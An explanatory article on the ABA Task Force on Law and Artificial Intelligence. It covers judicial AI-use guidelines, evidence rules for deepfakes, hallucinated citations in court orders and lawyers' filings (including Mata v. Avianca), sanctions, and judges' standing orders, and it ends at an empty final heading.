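# The ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence: its work on courts, evidence and deepfakes

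## The task force, its courts working group and the rules of evidence they worked with

From August 2023 to December 2025, the ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence, a group of lawyers, judges and technologists, studied how artificial intelligence (AI) affects legal practice in the United States. Its parent body, the American Bar Association (ABA), is the country's largest voluntary association of lawyers. The ABA accredits law schools and writes model rules of professional conduct, which state courts adopt in their own versions. It does not license lawyers, and judges do not have to follow its advice. The task force's Working Group on AI and the Courts dealt with whether judges should use AI in chambers, what they should do about AI errors in lawyers' filings, and how they should treat evidence that an AI system made or may have made.

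### Origins, people and products

Mary Smith launched the task force at the ABA's annual meeting in Denver in August 2023, as one of her first acts as the association's president. Generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a prompt, had reached the general public nine months earlier with the release of ChatGPT, and a court had already sanctioned a lawyer for misusing it. The American Bar Association's *Addressing the Legal Challenges of AI* (2024), the task force's Year 1 report, states that the task force's mission was to address AI's impact on the legal profession and the ethical questions that follow, offer insight into developing and using AI in a trustworthy way, and identify ways of dealing with the risks.

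Lucy Thomson chaired the task force, which had 50 members. Seven were special advisors, including former solicitor general Seth Waxman and former secretary of homeland security Michael Chertoff. The courts working group had three co-chairs: Maura Grossman, a lawyer and professor of computer science; Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge who once prosecuted domestic violence cases; and Herbert Dixon, a retired judge of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia. Paul Grimm, a retired federal trial judge from Maryland, was also a member of the task force. He and Grossman wrote the proposals the task force publicized for changing the rules of evidence.

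Much of the court work was teaching. In January 2024, Grimm and Grossman joined Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, for a webinar on deepfakes and the justice system. That June, Schlegel and Samuel Thumma, an Arizona appeals judge, took part in a webinar on court data. It covered AI transcription and interpreting, a Utah tool for assessing defendants before trial, and software that predicts case outcomes.

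The Year 1 report came out in August 2024. It covers legal ethics, legal education, access to justice and insurance, among other topics, and about four of its 41 pages are on the courts. The task force called for reliable tools and standards for telling real digital records from fake ones, criticized the patchwork of individual judges' orders about AI in filings, and summarized the changes Grimm and Grossman wanted to the evidence rules. It noted that opinions differed on judges' own use of generative AI, but took no position.

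Six members of the working group filled that gap in February 2025 with their *Guidelines for U.S. Judicial Officers Regarding the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The three co-chairs wrote them with Thumma and two federal judges, Allison Goddard and Xavier Rodriguez. They presented the guidelines the following month in the Sedona Conference's *Webinar on Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025). CLE Law Library's *AI Guidance from an ABA Working Group Just Issued* (2025) quotes their modest aim of offering "general, non-technical advice" to judicial officers in state and federal courts and the people who work with them.

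The task force released its second and last report on December 15, 2025 (Law360, *ABA Flags AI Fears*, 2025). Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist who summarized the 56-page report for the legal technology site LawNext, found that the largest change from a year earlier was that lawyers had moved from arguing over whether to use AI to arguing over how to supervise it, including "agentic" systems that chain tasks together with little human help. The task force also worried about a split between firms that can afford secure tools and firms that cannot.

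The Year 2 report's material on courts relies heavily on the February guidelines and their central principle that AI may assist a judge but never replace the judge's judgment. The rest of that material concerns disinformation and deepfakes. CyberScoop's *AI is causing all kinds of problems in the legal sector* quotes the task force's description of judges "grappling with questions surrounding the authenticity, validity, and reliability" of AI-generated evidence, both when someone offers a deepfake and when someone claims that real evidence is fake.

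Readers have disagreed about how far the task force went on the evidence rules. Joe Stephens, a Texas public defender writing in Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI's Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026), read the task force as suggesting that the existing rules may be insufficient. Ambrogi's more cautious summary is that judges are asking whether the rules are adequate. The cautious reading fits better with the Year 1 report, where Grimm and Grossman thought that, with some added procedure, the existing rules were adaptable enough to handle deepfakes without a higher standard of proof.

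The task force dissolved with its second report, and the ABA Center for Innovation took over its findings and recommendations. *As AI transforms the landscape, the ABA provides trusted guidance*, a 2026 ABA Journal article by the ABA's governmental affairs office, says the Center is to be a central resource for AI content, guidance and expertise. CyberScoop had reported in December 2025 that a group of "tech-savvy judges" at the ABA was still working on guidance about deepfakes as evidence. The article names no court project by the Center since the handover, so the status of that guidance is unclear.

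### Whose views the documents carry

The Year 1 report represents the opinions of its authors, who did not include every member of the task force, and is not the position of the American Bar Association. The ABA makes policy by a vote of its House of Delegates, a large assembly of representatives from bar groups around the country. According to a disclaimer in the report, neither the House nor the Board of Governors had reviewed or approved it. Reporters often attribute the task force's views to the ABA anyway. CyberScoop, for example, opened its account of the Year 2 report with what the ABA "believes."

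The guidelines represent the views of an even smaller group, the six people who signed them. Two of the six are sitting federal judges, which gives the advice some weight with colleagues, but it is not binding. The Grimm-Grossman proposals are the two authors' own, and the task force printed a summary of them, which does not amount to an endorsement.

The AI policies adopted by the House of Delegates are mostly about subjects other than evidence, and none of the five described here covers how a judge should authenticate a recording. The American Bar Association lists three resolutions from before the task force existed. The first, from 2019, urged courts and lawyers to address the ethical and legal issues that AI raises. The second, from 2022, opposed pretrial risk assessment tools unless their data are public and validated to show an absence of bias. The third, from February 2023, asked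 the makers and users of AI systems to keep them under human control and to be accountable for them. Since then, according to the ABA Journal, the association has adopted a 2025 policy favoring federal legislation against unauthorized replicas of a person's voice or likeness, and a February 2026 policy on protecting students from technology-facilitated abuse.

In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee, acting independently of the task force, issued Formal Opinion 512 on lawyers' duties when they use generative AI. Such opinions do not bind courts, but judges have treated them as persuasive when interpreting their own states' conduct rules.

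### Hallucinations and deepfakes

A hallucination is plausible but false output from generative AI. In law, the typical example is a court decision that does not exist. Hallucinations happen because language models, the systems behind chatbots, predict an answer word by word. Legal citations follow a rigid pattern of party names, volume, reporter and page, so a model can easily produce a citation that fits the pattern but refers to no real case. It can also cite a real case for something the court never held, which is harder to catch because anyone who looks up the case will find it.

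Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and special advisor to the task force, wrote in the American Bar Association's Year 1 report that AI tools built for lawyers also hallucinated, on 17% to 33% of a set of realistic and difficult queries. Those rates are for 2024 tools, but hallucinations still reach courts. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other invented content.

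Deepfakes differ from hallucinations in that a person intends the deception. A deepfake is realistic sound, image, video or text that someone has made or altered with AI and passes off as genuine. GPSolo's *Navigating Deepfakes in Litigation, Arbitration, and Mediation* (2026) explains that the name joins "fake" to "deep learning," the branch of machine learning that makes the forgeries possible. The first deepfakes appeared in 2017, and making one no longer takes much skill or money. The ABA Journal (2025) reports that at the ABA's 2025 technology conference Schlegel played a recording of his own voice threatening someone and asking who would believe them over a judge. He wanted to show that anyone with access to a person's voice could fake such a recording.

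Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a party caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. Scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend. The task force's Year 1 report treats a lawyer's deliberate use of it as improper, on the same page where it discusses false evidence made with AI. A court can therefore err by admitting a forgery or by excluding a genuine recording, and a rule that guards against one error tends to make the other more likely.

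### Judge, jury and the tests for evidence

In an American jury trial, the judge acts as gatekeeper, deciding which evidence the jury may see and hear. The jury is the fact-finder and decides which of the admitted evidence to believe, if any. Where there is no jury, the judge does both jobs. Federal judges apply the Federal Rules of Evidence to decide what to admit, and most states have modeled their own rules on them. The party offering an item of evidence is its proponent, and the party objecting is the opponent.

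An item of evidence must be relevant, which under Rule 401 means only that it has some tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. It must also be authentic. Under Rule 901, the proponent must offer evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the proponent claims it is. The rule lists ways to do this. A witness who was present can say that a video shows what happened, someone who knows the speaker can identify a voice, and distinctive details in a message can point to its author. For the output of a process or system, the example in Rule 901(b)(9) is evidence that the process or system produces an accurate result.

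"Sufficient to support a finding" is a low standard. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the item is genuine. A preponderance of the evidence is a higher standard, under which the judge must be persuaded that the fact is more likely true than not. Suppose a woman testifies that she recognizes her former husband's voice in a threatening voicemail, and his expert testifies that the voice is a clone. After hearing both, the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the voicemail is genuine. The voicemail would go to the jury under the lower standard, because reasonable jurors could believe the woman, but the judge would exclude it under a preponderance standard. Much of the argument over deepfakes is about which standard should apply, and to whom.

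The low standard worked tolerably well while recordings were difficult to forge. Stephen Embry, a former defense lawyer who shared a conference panel with Judge Rodriguez, recalled in the ABA Journal that lawyers had only to show "the thing is what it purports to be," and courts often accepted it. Voice cloning weakens that practice because the woman in the example may be honest but mistaken. Jurors may not spot the fake either. *Deepfakes in Court* (2025), a law review article on national security cases, cites a 2021 experiment that found people cannot detect deepfakes but think they can.

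FindLaw contrasts two state court decisions on authenticating video. In *Mooney v. State* (2024), the Supreme Court of Maryland allowed a party to authenticate a video by combining testimony with circumstantial evidence, even though the witness had not seen every event in it. In *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court found the foundation for some video clips inadequate. The original camera feed was unavailable, nobody had explained a significant part of the chain of custody, and the court thought it risky to rely on matching details alone now that deepfakes are common. The decisions are compatible, since circumstantial evidence can be enough to authenticate a video but is weaker when the file's history has gaps.

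Rule 702 governs expert witnesses and applies the higher standard. The proponent must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts, the methods are reliable, and the expert applied them reliably to the case. Lawyers often call this the *Daubert* test, after the 1993 Supreme Court decision that made trial judges responsible for screening scientific evidence. The rule matters for AI because a machine's output can resemble an expert's opinion even though no expert takes the stand to answer questions about it.

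Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, *substantially* outweighs the evidence's probative value, meaning its power to prove something. The word "substantially" favors admission, so the evidence comes in when the danger and the probative value are about equal.

Any stricter test also costs money. *The End of Reality?* (2025), by NAPCO, an association of court leaders, reports that digital forensic experts charge from a few hundred dollars for hourly consulting to several thousand for a project. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor at Loyola Marymount, told the ABA Journal that who pays is a question of access to justice. For a tenant or a parent in a custody dispute who has no lawyer, the expert's fee may determine whether a court hears an authentic recording.

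### How a federal rule changes

Neither the ABA nor its task force can amend any of these rules. A change starts with the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a panel of judges, lawyers and officials within the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body. Anyone may send the committee a proposal, as Grimm and Grossman did. If its members want to proceed, they draft a text and ask a senior panel, the Standing Committee, for permission to publish it. The public then has about six months to comment. After reading the comments, the Advisory Committee either abandons the draft or sends it, with any revisions, through the Standing Committee and the full Judicial Conference to the Supreme Court. If the justices adopt the amendment, they send it to Congress by May 1, and it takes effect on December 1 unless Congress blocks it by law.

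The whole process usually takes two to three years, a long time in AI, and a proposal can fail at almost any stage. The committee discussed deepfakes at its meeting of November 8, 2024, after an earlier decision that the task force described as "wait-and-see." Nearly two years later, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) still described a new Rule 901(c) as a working draft. By late 2026, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, amid complaints about the burden on litigators and trouble agreeing on what counts as AI.

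## How judges and court staff may use AI

The working group's February 2025 guidelines rest on the premise that judicial authority belongs to judges alone, so a judge who uses AI remains responsible for everything in the resulting order. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) adds two reasons for caution. Generative AI does not exercise judgment or discretion, which are central to deciding a case. It may also bring in facts or arguments from outside the case, which the parties cannot rebut because they have never seen them.

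The guidelines are only a few pages long and do not set out a procedure, but a judge can apply them to a task in a natural order, starting with whether AI may do the task and ending with whether to disclose that AI was used.

### Choosing the task and the tool

The paper lists 14 permitted uses without ranking them by risk. Errors would do the least harm in scheduling, time and workload studies, analysis of a court's operational data, and document management, where they would mostly waste staff time.

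Parties may rely on the results of six more uses: standard notices, routine administrative orders, proofreading of draft opinions, preliminary transcripts, preliminary translations, and accessibility services such as help for people without lawyers. A wrong date on a notice could make a tenant miss an eviction hearing. The authors limit transcripts and translations to unofficial versions, but they put no similar limit on help for people without lawyers, who are the least likely to notice a wrong answer.

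Judges and court staff may use AI to do legal research, summarize briefs and exhibits, build timelines of events, and check whether a party has misstated the law or left out relevant authority. These four uses can affect who wins. The work stays inside chambers, so the parties usually cannot see an error until it appears in a ruling.

The guidelines' list of uses does not include deciding cases. Schlegel told the ABA Journal that the social contract calls for "a human being struggling through the difficulties of a case." The guidelines advise "great caution" in using AI for decisions on pretrial release and the consequences of a conviction, but they do not ban it. They call it critically important how the tool was trained and tested for validity, reliability and bias. A judge who cannot find out how a tool was tested therefore has a good reason not to use it, but the guidelines do not instruct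 the judge to avoid it. The ABA's 2022 resolution on pretrial tools was stricter.

Even for permitted tasks, judges and court staff need a suitable tool, which for legal research means one trained on a comprehensive collection of reputable legal authorities. A general chatbot may have been trained on the internet at large, and its answer to the same question can change from day to day. In a survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), one judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI version were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used.

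The guidelines state that, as of February 2025, no known tool had fully solved the hallucination problem. That still seems to be true. Jaitley and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that research tools with access to real case collections can reduce the risk of fake cases, but that other errors, such as misstating what a case decided, are harder to eliminate. They were commenting on survey answers and had not tested any products.

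### Confidentiality, checking and disclosure

Under the guidelines, judges should keep confidential, privileged and health information out of prompts unless they are reasonably confident that the tool will protect it, because some developers train their models on what users type or share it with others. In *AI in Chambers*, a guide to his own evolving practice, Schlegel (2025) says he would never put a sealed filing into a public AI platform. For ordinary public filings, he accepts a paid consumer product if the user turns off the setting that lets the company train on the content. He also warns against sharing links to chats, because some shared ChatGPT conversations had appeared in Google searches.

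A human must then verify the output. The guidelines name two biases that make this harder: automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer without validating it, and confirmation bias, the tendency to accept an answer because it fits what one already believes. A clerk who reads a fluent summary first may search the brief for passages that support it and skim the rest. A judge who already doubts the plaintiff may not question a summary that makes the plaintiff look weak.

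Local rules may require a judge to disclose AI use. The guidelines connect this disclosure to the duty to avoid *ex parte* communication, meaning contact about a case that does not include all the parties. They do not recommend disclosure where no rule requires it. Disclosure within chambers also matters, because a judge who does not know that a clerk used AI cannot check for AI errors. Several judges in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues did not know whether their staff used AI.

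### A worked example

Suppose a judge is about to hear a motion to dismiss a contract claim and wants a summary of the two briefs and a timeline. Schlegel's ten-phase guide is written for appeals, but he says trial judges can adapt it for routine motions. In the first phase, before anyone uses AI, the judge reads the briefs, does some preliminary research and decides whether the case is suitable for AI help.

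The clerk confirms that nothing in the briefs or exhibits is sealed, then asks the tool for a neutral summary of each side's arguments, with page references and no conclusions. The clerk checks each point against the cited page. If the summary falsely quotes the defendant as conceding that a delivery was late, the clerk catches the error at this step. The clerk then reads through both briefs for arguments the tool left out.

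The clerk checks each timeline entry against the exhibits, not just the briefs, because each side tells the story its own way. If the plaintiff's brief dates a cancellation notice to March 3 but the email itself is dated March 8, a timeline that gives March 3 as fact favors the plaintiff. In his sample prompts, Schlegel asks the tool to separate disputed facts from undisputed ones, and the clerk has to check that sorting too.

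A false quotation can also come from a lawyer. If the plaintiff's brief attributes an invented sentence to a real precedent and the AI tool summarizes the brief accurately, a clerk who compares the summary with the brief will see no discrepancy. The clerk will find the error only by opening the precedent. Schlegel puts this check in his eighth phase, where citation software looks for fabricated cases and a person confirms that every citation is accurate, still good law and properly quoted. In the seventh phase he has the AI flag suspicious citations, which is a useful filter but doesn't replace opening the case. A judge who plans to rely on the summary at the hearing needs the human check before then.

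### Three rulings with false material

In the summer of 2025, parties or their lawyers pointed out false material in three American court rulings.

The New Jersey ruling came in a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix, which Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss on June 30, 2025. Defense counsel wrote to him on July 22 about errors in the opinion. Senator Charles Grassley (2025), chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, recounted in a letter to the judge that counsel had found statements wrongly attributed to the defendants, quotations missing from the decisions cited for them, and cases described as wins for the wrong side. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against an unwritten chambers policy, and that chambers had mistakenly released an early draft before the usual review. He withdrew the opinion on July 23 and reached the same result in a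 new one in August. According to The Washington Times (2025), defense counsel had also told Neals that litigants in other cases had already cited the original opinion as precedent. Schlegel had this danger in mind when he told the ABA Journal that lawyers who make mistakes get sanctioned, but "when judges do it, it becomes the law."

In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges. His order of July 20, 2025, named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case, attributed to the law four phrases that are not in it, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate (2025) explained, much as Neals had, that a law clerk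 had used Perplexity, an AI tool, to help draft the order, and that chambers had posted an early draft without the normal review.

That explanation became harder to accept in October 2026, when the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled on a later order in the case. Wingate's corrected version of the July order still cited a case that does not exist, although a news site had questioned the citation in July 2025. Either the corrected order also went out without a full citation check, or the check failed. The appeals court threw out Wingate's injunction and gave the case to another judge, citing "extraordinarily grave errors," but imposed no sanction. The third judge on the panel agreed with that outcome but did not join the rest of the opinion. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that Mississippi can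 enforce the law again while the case proceeds.

The Georgia error seems to have come from outside the court. A woman asked a trial court to reopen her divorce because her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before serving her by public notice. The judge refused, in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases, which the woman pointed out on appeal. Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, wrote for the state's Court of Appeals that the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order and had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. The appeals court made no finding about how the cases got into the order, and could only speculate that AI had drafted the lawyer's brief on appeal. It vacated the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined the lawyer. Comparing the order with the lawyer's earlier filing would not have exposed the fake cases, because both documents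 cited them.

Both federal judges tightened their procedures. Neals put his ban on generative AI for legal research and drafting into writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach a printed copy of each cited case. The printing rule is a simple way to catch invented cases, since nobody can print a case that does not exist. It would have caught the fake citations in Georgia, but not the invented plaintiffs in Mississippi, which a clerk could find only by checking the case file.

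### Court policies and judges' habits

The federal courts issued interim guidance on July 31, 2025, eight days after both federal judges withdrew their orders. The timing may be a coincidence, because the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) had set up its own AI task force earlier that year. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI and advises "extreme caution" on novel legal questions. It recommends independently verifying all output and suggests that courts define the tasks for which staff may use approved tools. It also advises users to consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.

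The office called this guidance temporary. Grassley wanted formal rules. His speech, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, urged the courts to treat the episode as a wake-up call. A year later, Robinson still listed more formal rules for judges' chambers as something to watch for.

State courts have set different rules. In July 2025 California's Judicial Council let each court choose whether to ban generative AI or allow it under a policy (Clough, *California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges*, 2025). New York's interim policy of October 2025 covers court-owned devices and any court work that judges or staff do on other devices (Bloomberg Law, *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*, 2025). A complete ban would be hard to carry out. Neals noted that common research tools now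 include AI that users cannot avoid, and both his and Wingate's citation checkers contain AI.

The best figures on use come from a December 2025 survey by Jaitley and colleagues, including Judge Rodriguez, who wrote the guidelines with five others. They surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 replied. About 62% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30%. Two of 110 judges said they used AI to make decisions, which the guidelines reserve for humans. A third of judges permitted AI in chambers, 20% formally prohibited it, and 24% had no official policy. Fewer than four in ten recalled their court administration offering any training.

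These numbers are rough. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond, and 15 judges who reported using an AI tool also said they did not use AI in their work. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a National Center for State Courts report in which every judge used generative AI. Those judges were identified as early adopters, so the report cannot show how common AI use is among judges.

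Three judges who helped write the guidelines use AI to different extents. Goddard told the ABA Journal that she uses it to build timelines, summarize transcripts for settlement conferences and suggest questions for the parties in technical cases. She said some of the suggestions are "junk," but they help her think. She and her clerks also check for hallucinated cases before they send out an order. Schlegel uses AI to search long case records and summarize testimony, and advises colleagues to treat it like a first-year law clerk. Thumma mostly uses it for "law-adjacent" work, such as writing articles and simplifying the rules for protective orders.

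Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, told an ABA conference that he had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that came up (as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026)). This leaves little time to check the answer, but a judge who reads it aloud gives both sides a chance to challenge it immediately, which they would not get if a clerk did the research in chambers.

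### Does checking cancel the time saved, and do summaries steer the judge?

AI may save no time on some tasks if a person must verify everything. Schlegel told the ABA Journal that AI saves him time with large records because its results cite directly to the record. Finding every mention of a knife in a 3,000-page transcript might take a clerk a day, while looking up a dozen cited pages takes minutes. But looking up those pages reveals only false entries. If the tool missed a thirteenth mention, the clerk would have to read the transcript to find it. For two short briefs, I expect a full check of an AI summary to take about as long as writing the summary by hand.

 

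Schlegel leaves the question open, and his ninth phase has chambers track each month whether AI reduced drafting time and the number of revisions.

A second objection is that a summary of the briefs shapes the decision. Whoever writes it chooses which argument comes first, how much space each one gets and what to leave out, and a judge who reads only the summary leaves those choices to its writer. Law clerks' memos, which judges have long relied on, have the same effect, but a judge can ask the clerk, who has read the brief, why he or she left an argument out. The guidelines warn judges about becoming "anchored" to an AI response, yet they allow AI summaries of briefs without telling the judge to read the briefs first.

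Schlegel's guide fills that gap by putting the judge's own reading before any use of AI. He then has the tool give the strongest argument for the lower court's ruling, followed by the best counterargument. This order protects against anchoring, but it gives up the reading time that a summary might have saved. It protects less against confirmation bias, because a judge who is already leaning toward a decision may too easily accept a summary or draft that agrees with it. Asking for a counterargument helps only if the judge is still willing to reconsider.

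## Fabricated citations in filings and judges' standing orders

The invented cases in the Georgia divorce probably reached the judge through a lawyer's draft. The best-known example of such a filing is from March 2023, when two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Soon after their mistake became news, judges began to address AI in standing orders, which are general instructions to everyone who files in their courts.

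### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had suspended the deadline. As Judge P. Kevin Castel recounted in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Schwartz had always practiced in state court, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT, which he believed was a kind of "super search engine."

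Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue his side, and it did so without citing any cases. When he asked for supporting cases, and then for more, it invented them. He had only excerpts of the decisions and could not find the full text of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief on March 1, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style but had not opened any of the cases.

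Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but told himself that the cases might be unpublished. Castel searched for the cases himself, could not find several, and ordered LoDuca to file copies. LoDuca got extra time by falsely claiming that he was on vacation; Schwartz was the one who was away. On April 25, LoDuca filed an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with more of ChatGPT's text attached as the decisions. One of them, *Varghese*, begins as a wrongful death suit and turns into the complaint of a man who lost his seat on an overbooked flight. The lawyers did not admit where the cases came from until May 25, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished.

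Castel dismissed Mata's claim as too late and imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He did not punish them for using ChatGPT, and wrote that there is nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for help. In his circuit, a judge who starts sanctions proceedings without a request from the other side must find bad faith, and sloppy research alone does not meet that test. Castel found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing without checking anything and by lying about the vacation. He found that Schwartz had done so by staying silent about the missing *Varghese* opinion and by claiming that ChatGPT had only supplemented his research, when it was nearly all the research he had done. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had owned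 up soon after Avianca's reply.

### How many cases, and whose

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database held 1,455 decisions in May 2026. Robert reports that it held 2,334 by late November. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587, while experts, judges and others made up most of the rest. Lawyers accounted for 14 American entries in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in a little over nine months of 2026.

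Charlotin sorts the errors by type. His entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven real cases that the lawyers misrepresented. Other entries involve invented exhibits. Errors may be becoming harder to spot. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes the Fifth Circuit's remark in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law. Software that checks only whether a case exists will not catch these errors.

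Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He includes a decision if the court discussed the AI material in more than a passing reference and found, or at least implied, that a party relied on it. He makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The database therefore misses every fake citation that nobody noticed, and those that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote anything about them. It also cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were written with the help of AI.

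The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 logged so far in the fourth. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools explain most of the decline, and that hallucinations are not a major problem, "all things considered." The decline may be real, but the latest quarters are the least complete because he adds older decisions as he finds them. Some judges may also have stopped writing about a mistake that no longer surprises them.

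### Sanctions in 2026

Most fines are small, with a median of $3,000 among Vaquill's American lawyer cases with a dollar figure. The largest total, $110,204, came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon. Joanne Couvrette had sued her brothers for control of the family winery and asked for $12 million. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*, her lawyers filed three briefs with 15 citations to nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. When the other side pointed them out, lead counsel Stephen Brigandi deleted the false material and refiled, which Judge Mark Clarke called an attempted cover-up.

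Clarke fined Brigandi $15,500. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) explains that Clarke borrowed a formula from the Oregon Court of Appeals, which Vaquill gives as $500 per fake case and $1,000 per fake quotation. Most of the other money he ordered paid was for the brothers' legal fees. Clarke also permanently dismissed the suit in a December 2025 opinion, so the client lost far more than either lawyer. He thought she shared the blame because she had probably used the AI herself. The plaintiffs appealed in July 2026.

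Suspension can be a harsher penalty than a fine. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit barred Mike Singh Sethi from practicing before it for six months over a brief with hallucinations and false statements about his use of AI. The immigration appeals board then suspended him for the same period, despite his argument that a disclosure or verification requirement would have dealt with the risk (Mullane, *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, 2026). In November, Ohio's Supreme Court suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely, but her four hallucinated cases were only part of a long record of misconduct (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026).

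Lawyers' dishonesty after the fabricated citations were discovered explains much of the severity of the sanctions. The Ninth Circuit wrote that prompt disclosure and an apology might have earned Sethi a lighter sanction. The Fifth Circuit made a similar point in *Fletcher v. Experian*, where a lawyer paid $2,500 after giving evasive answers about her reply brief (Coale 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*).

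### What lawyers have to check

In 2024, the American Bar Association task force's Year 1 report described lawyers as responsible for confirming the "existence, accuracy, and appropriateness" of every citation they file, whether or not the court has a rule about AI. Confirming that a case exists is therefore not enough. The report added that a lead lawyer answers for associates, paralegals and anyone else who uses AI on the lawyer's behalf. LoDuca failed in that duty when he signed Schwartz's brief without asking where the cases came from.

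In Formal Opinion 512, the ABA ethics committee said the duty of competence does not require lawyers to become AI experts, but they must reasonably understand what the particular tool they use can and cannot do. The duty of candor requires them to review AI output before it goes to a court, correct false citations and misstatements of law, and make sure they have not left out controlling authority. Under the duty of supervision, the lawyers who manage a firm must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must see that staff are trained to follow them.

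The committee also wrote that the right amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task." (GAI is its abbreviation for generative AI.) It did not exempt court citations from review, and there is evidence that AI products made for lawyers also hallucinate. The Year 1 report's hallucination rates of 17% to 33% come from a Stanford study, published in 2025, in which Varun Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These tools search a collection of real legal documents and have a language model write an answer from the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the study as evidence that the method does not prevent hallucinations.

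Magesh and colleagues' percentages include answers that misstated the law or cited a real source for something it did not support, so they are not rates of invented cases. Newer products may do better. Court records since 2024 show that errors persist, but not how often. In April 2026, in *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, and the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies. Of the 117 entries for American lawyers in Charlotin's database that name a tool, Vaquill found that roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

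### Four kinds of order

Some judges require people to disclose their use of AI in filings. In June 2023, Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Philadelphia, ordered anyone who used AI "in any way" in preparing a filing to disclose it and certify that every citation was accurate. Because the order refers to "AI" rather than "generative AI," someone reading it literally might disclose the use of a grammar checker.

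Others require a certificate whether or not the filer used AI. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued the first well-known order of this kind on May 30, 2023, while the *Mata* sanctions were still pending. Each filer had to certify either that generative AI would not draft any part of a filing or that a human would check anything it drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Starr said he would strike filings from anyone who did not submit a certificate.

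A few judges prohibit AI. Michael Newman, a federal judge in Ohio, banned its use in preparing any filing but exempted legal search engines such as Westlaw and internet search engines such as Google. The exemption was clear enough in 2023, but Westlaw and Google search have since added generative AI, and it is hard to say what the ban now covers.

The mildest approach is to remind filers of powers the court already has. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* lists what counts as fabricated: nonexistent citations, false quotations, real cases cited for unrelated propositions, and facts with no basis in the record. It warns that the court may strike the filing and impose sanctions.

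### The dispute over standing orders

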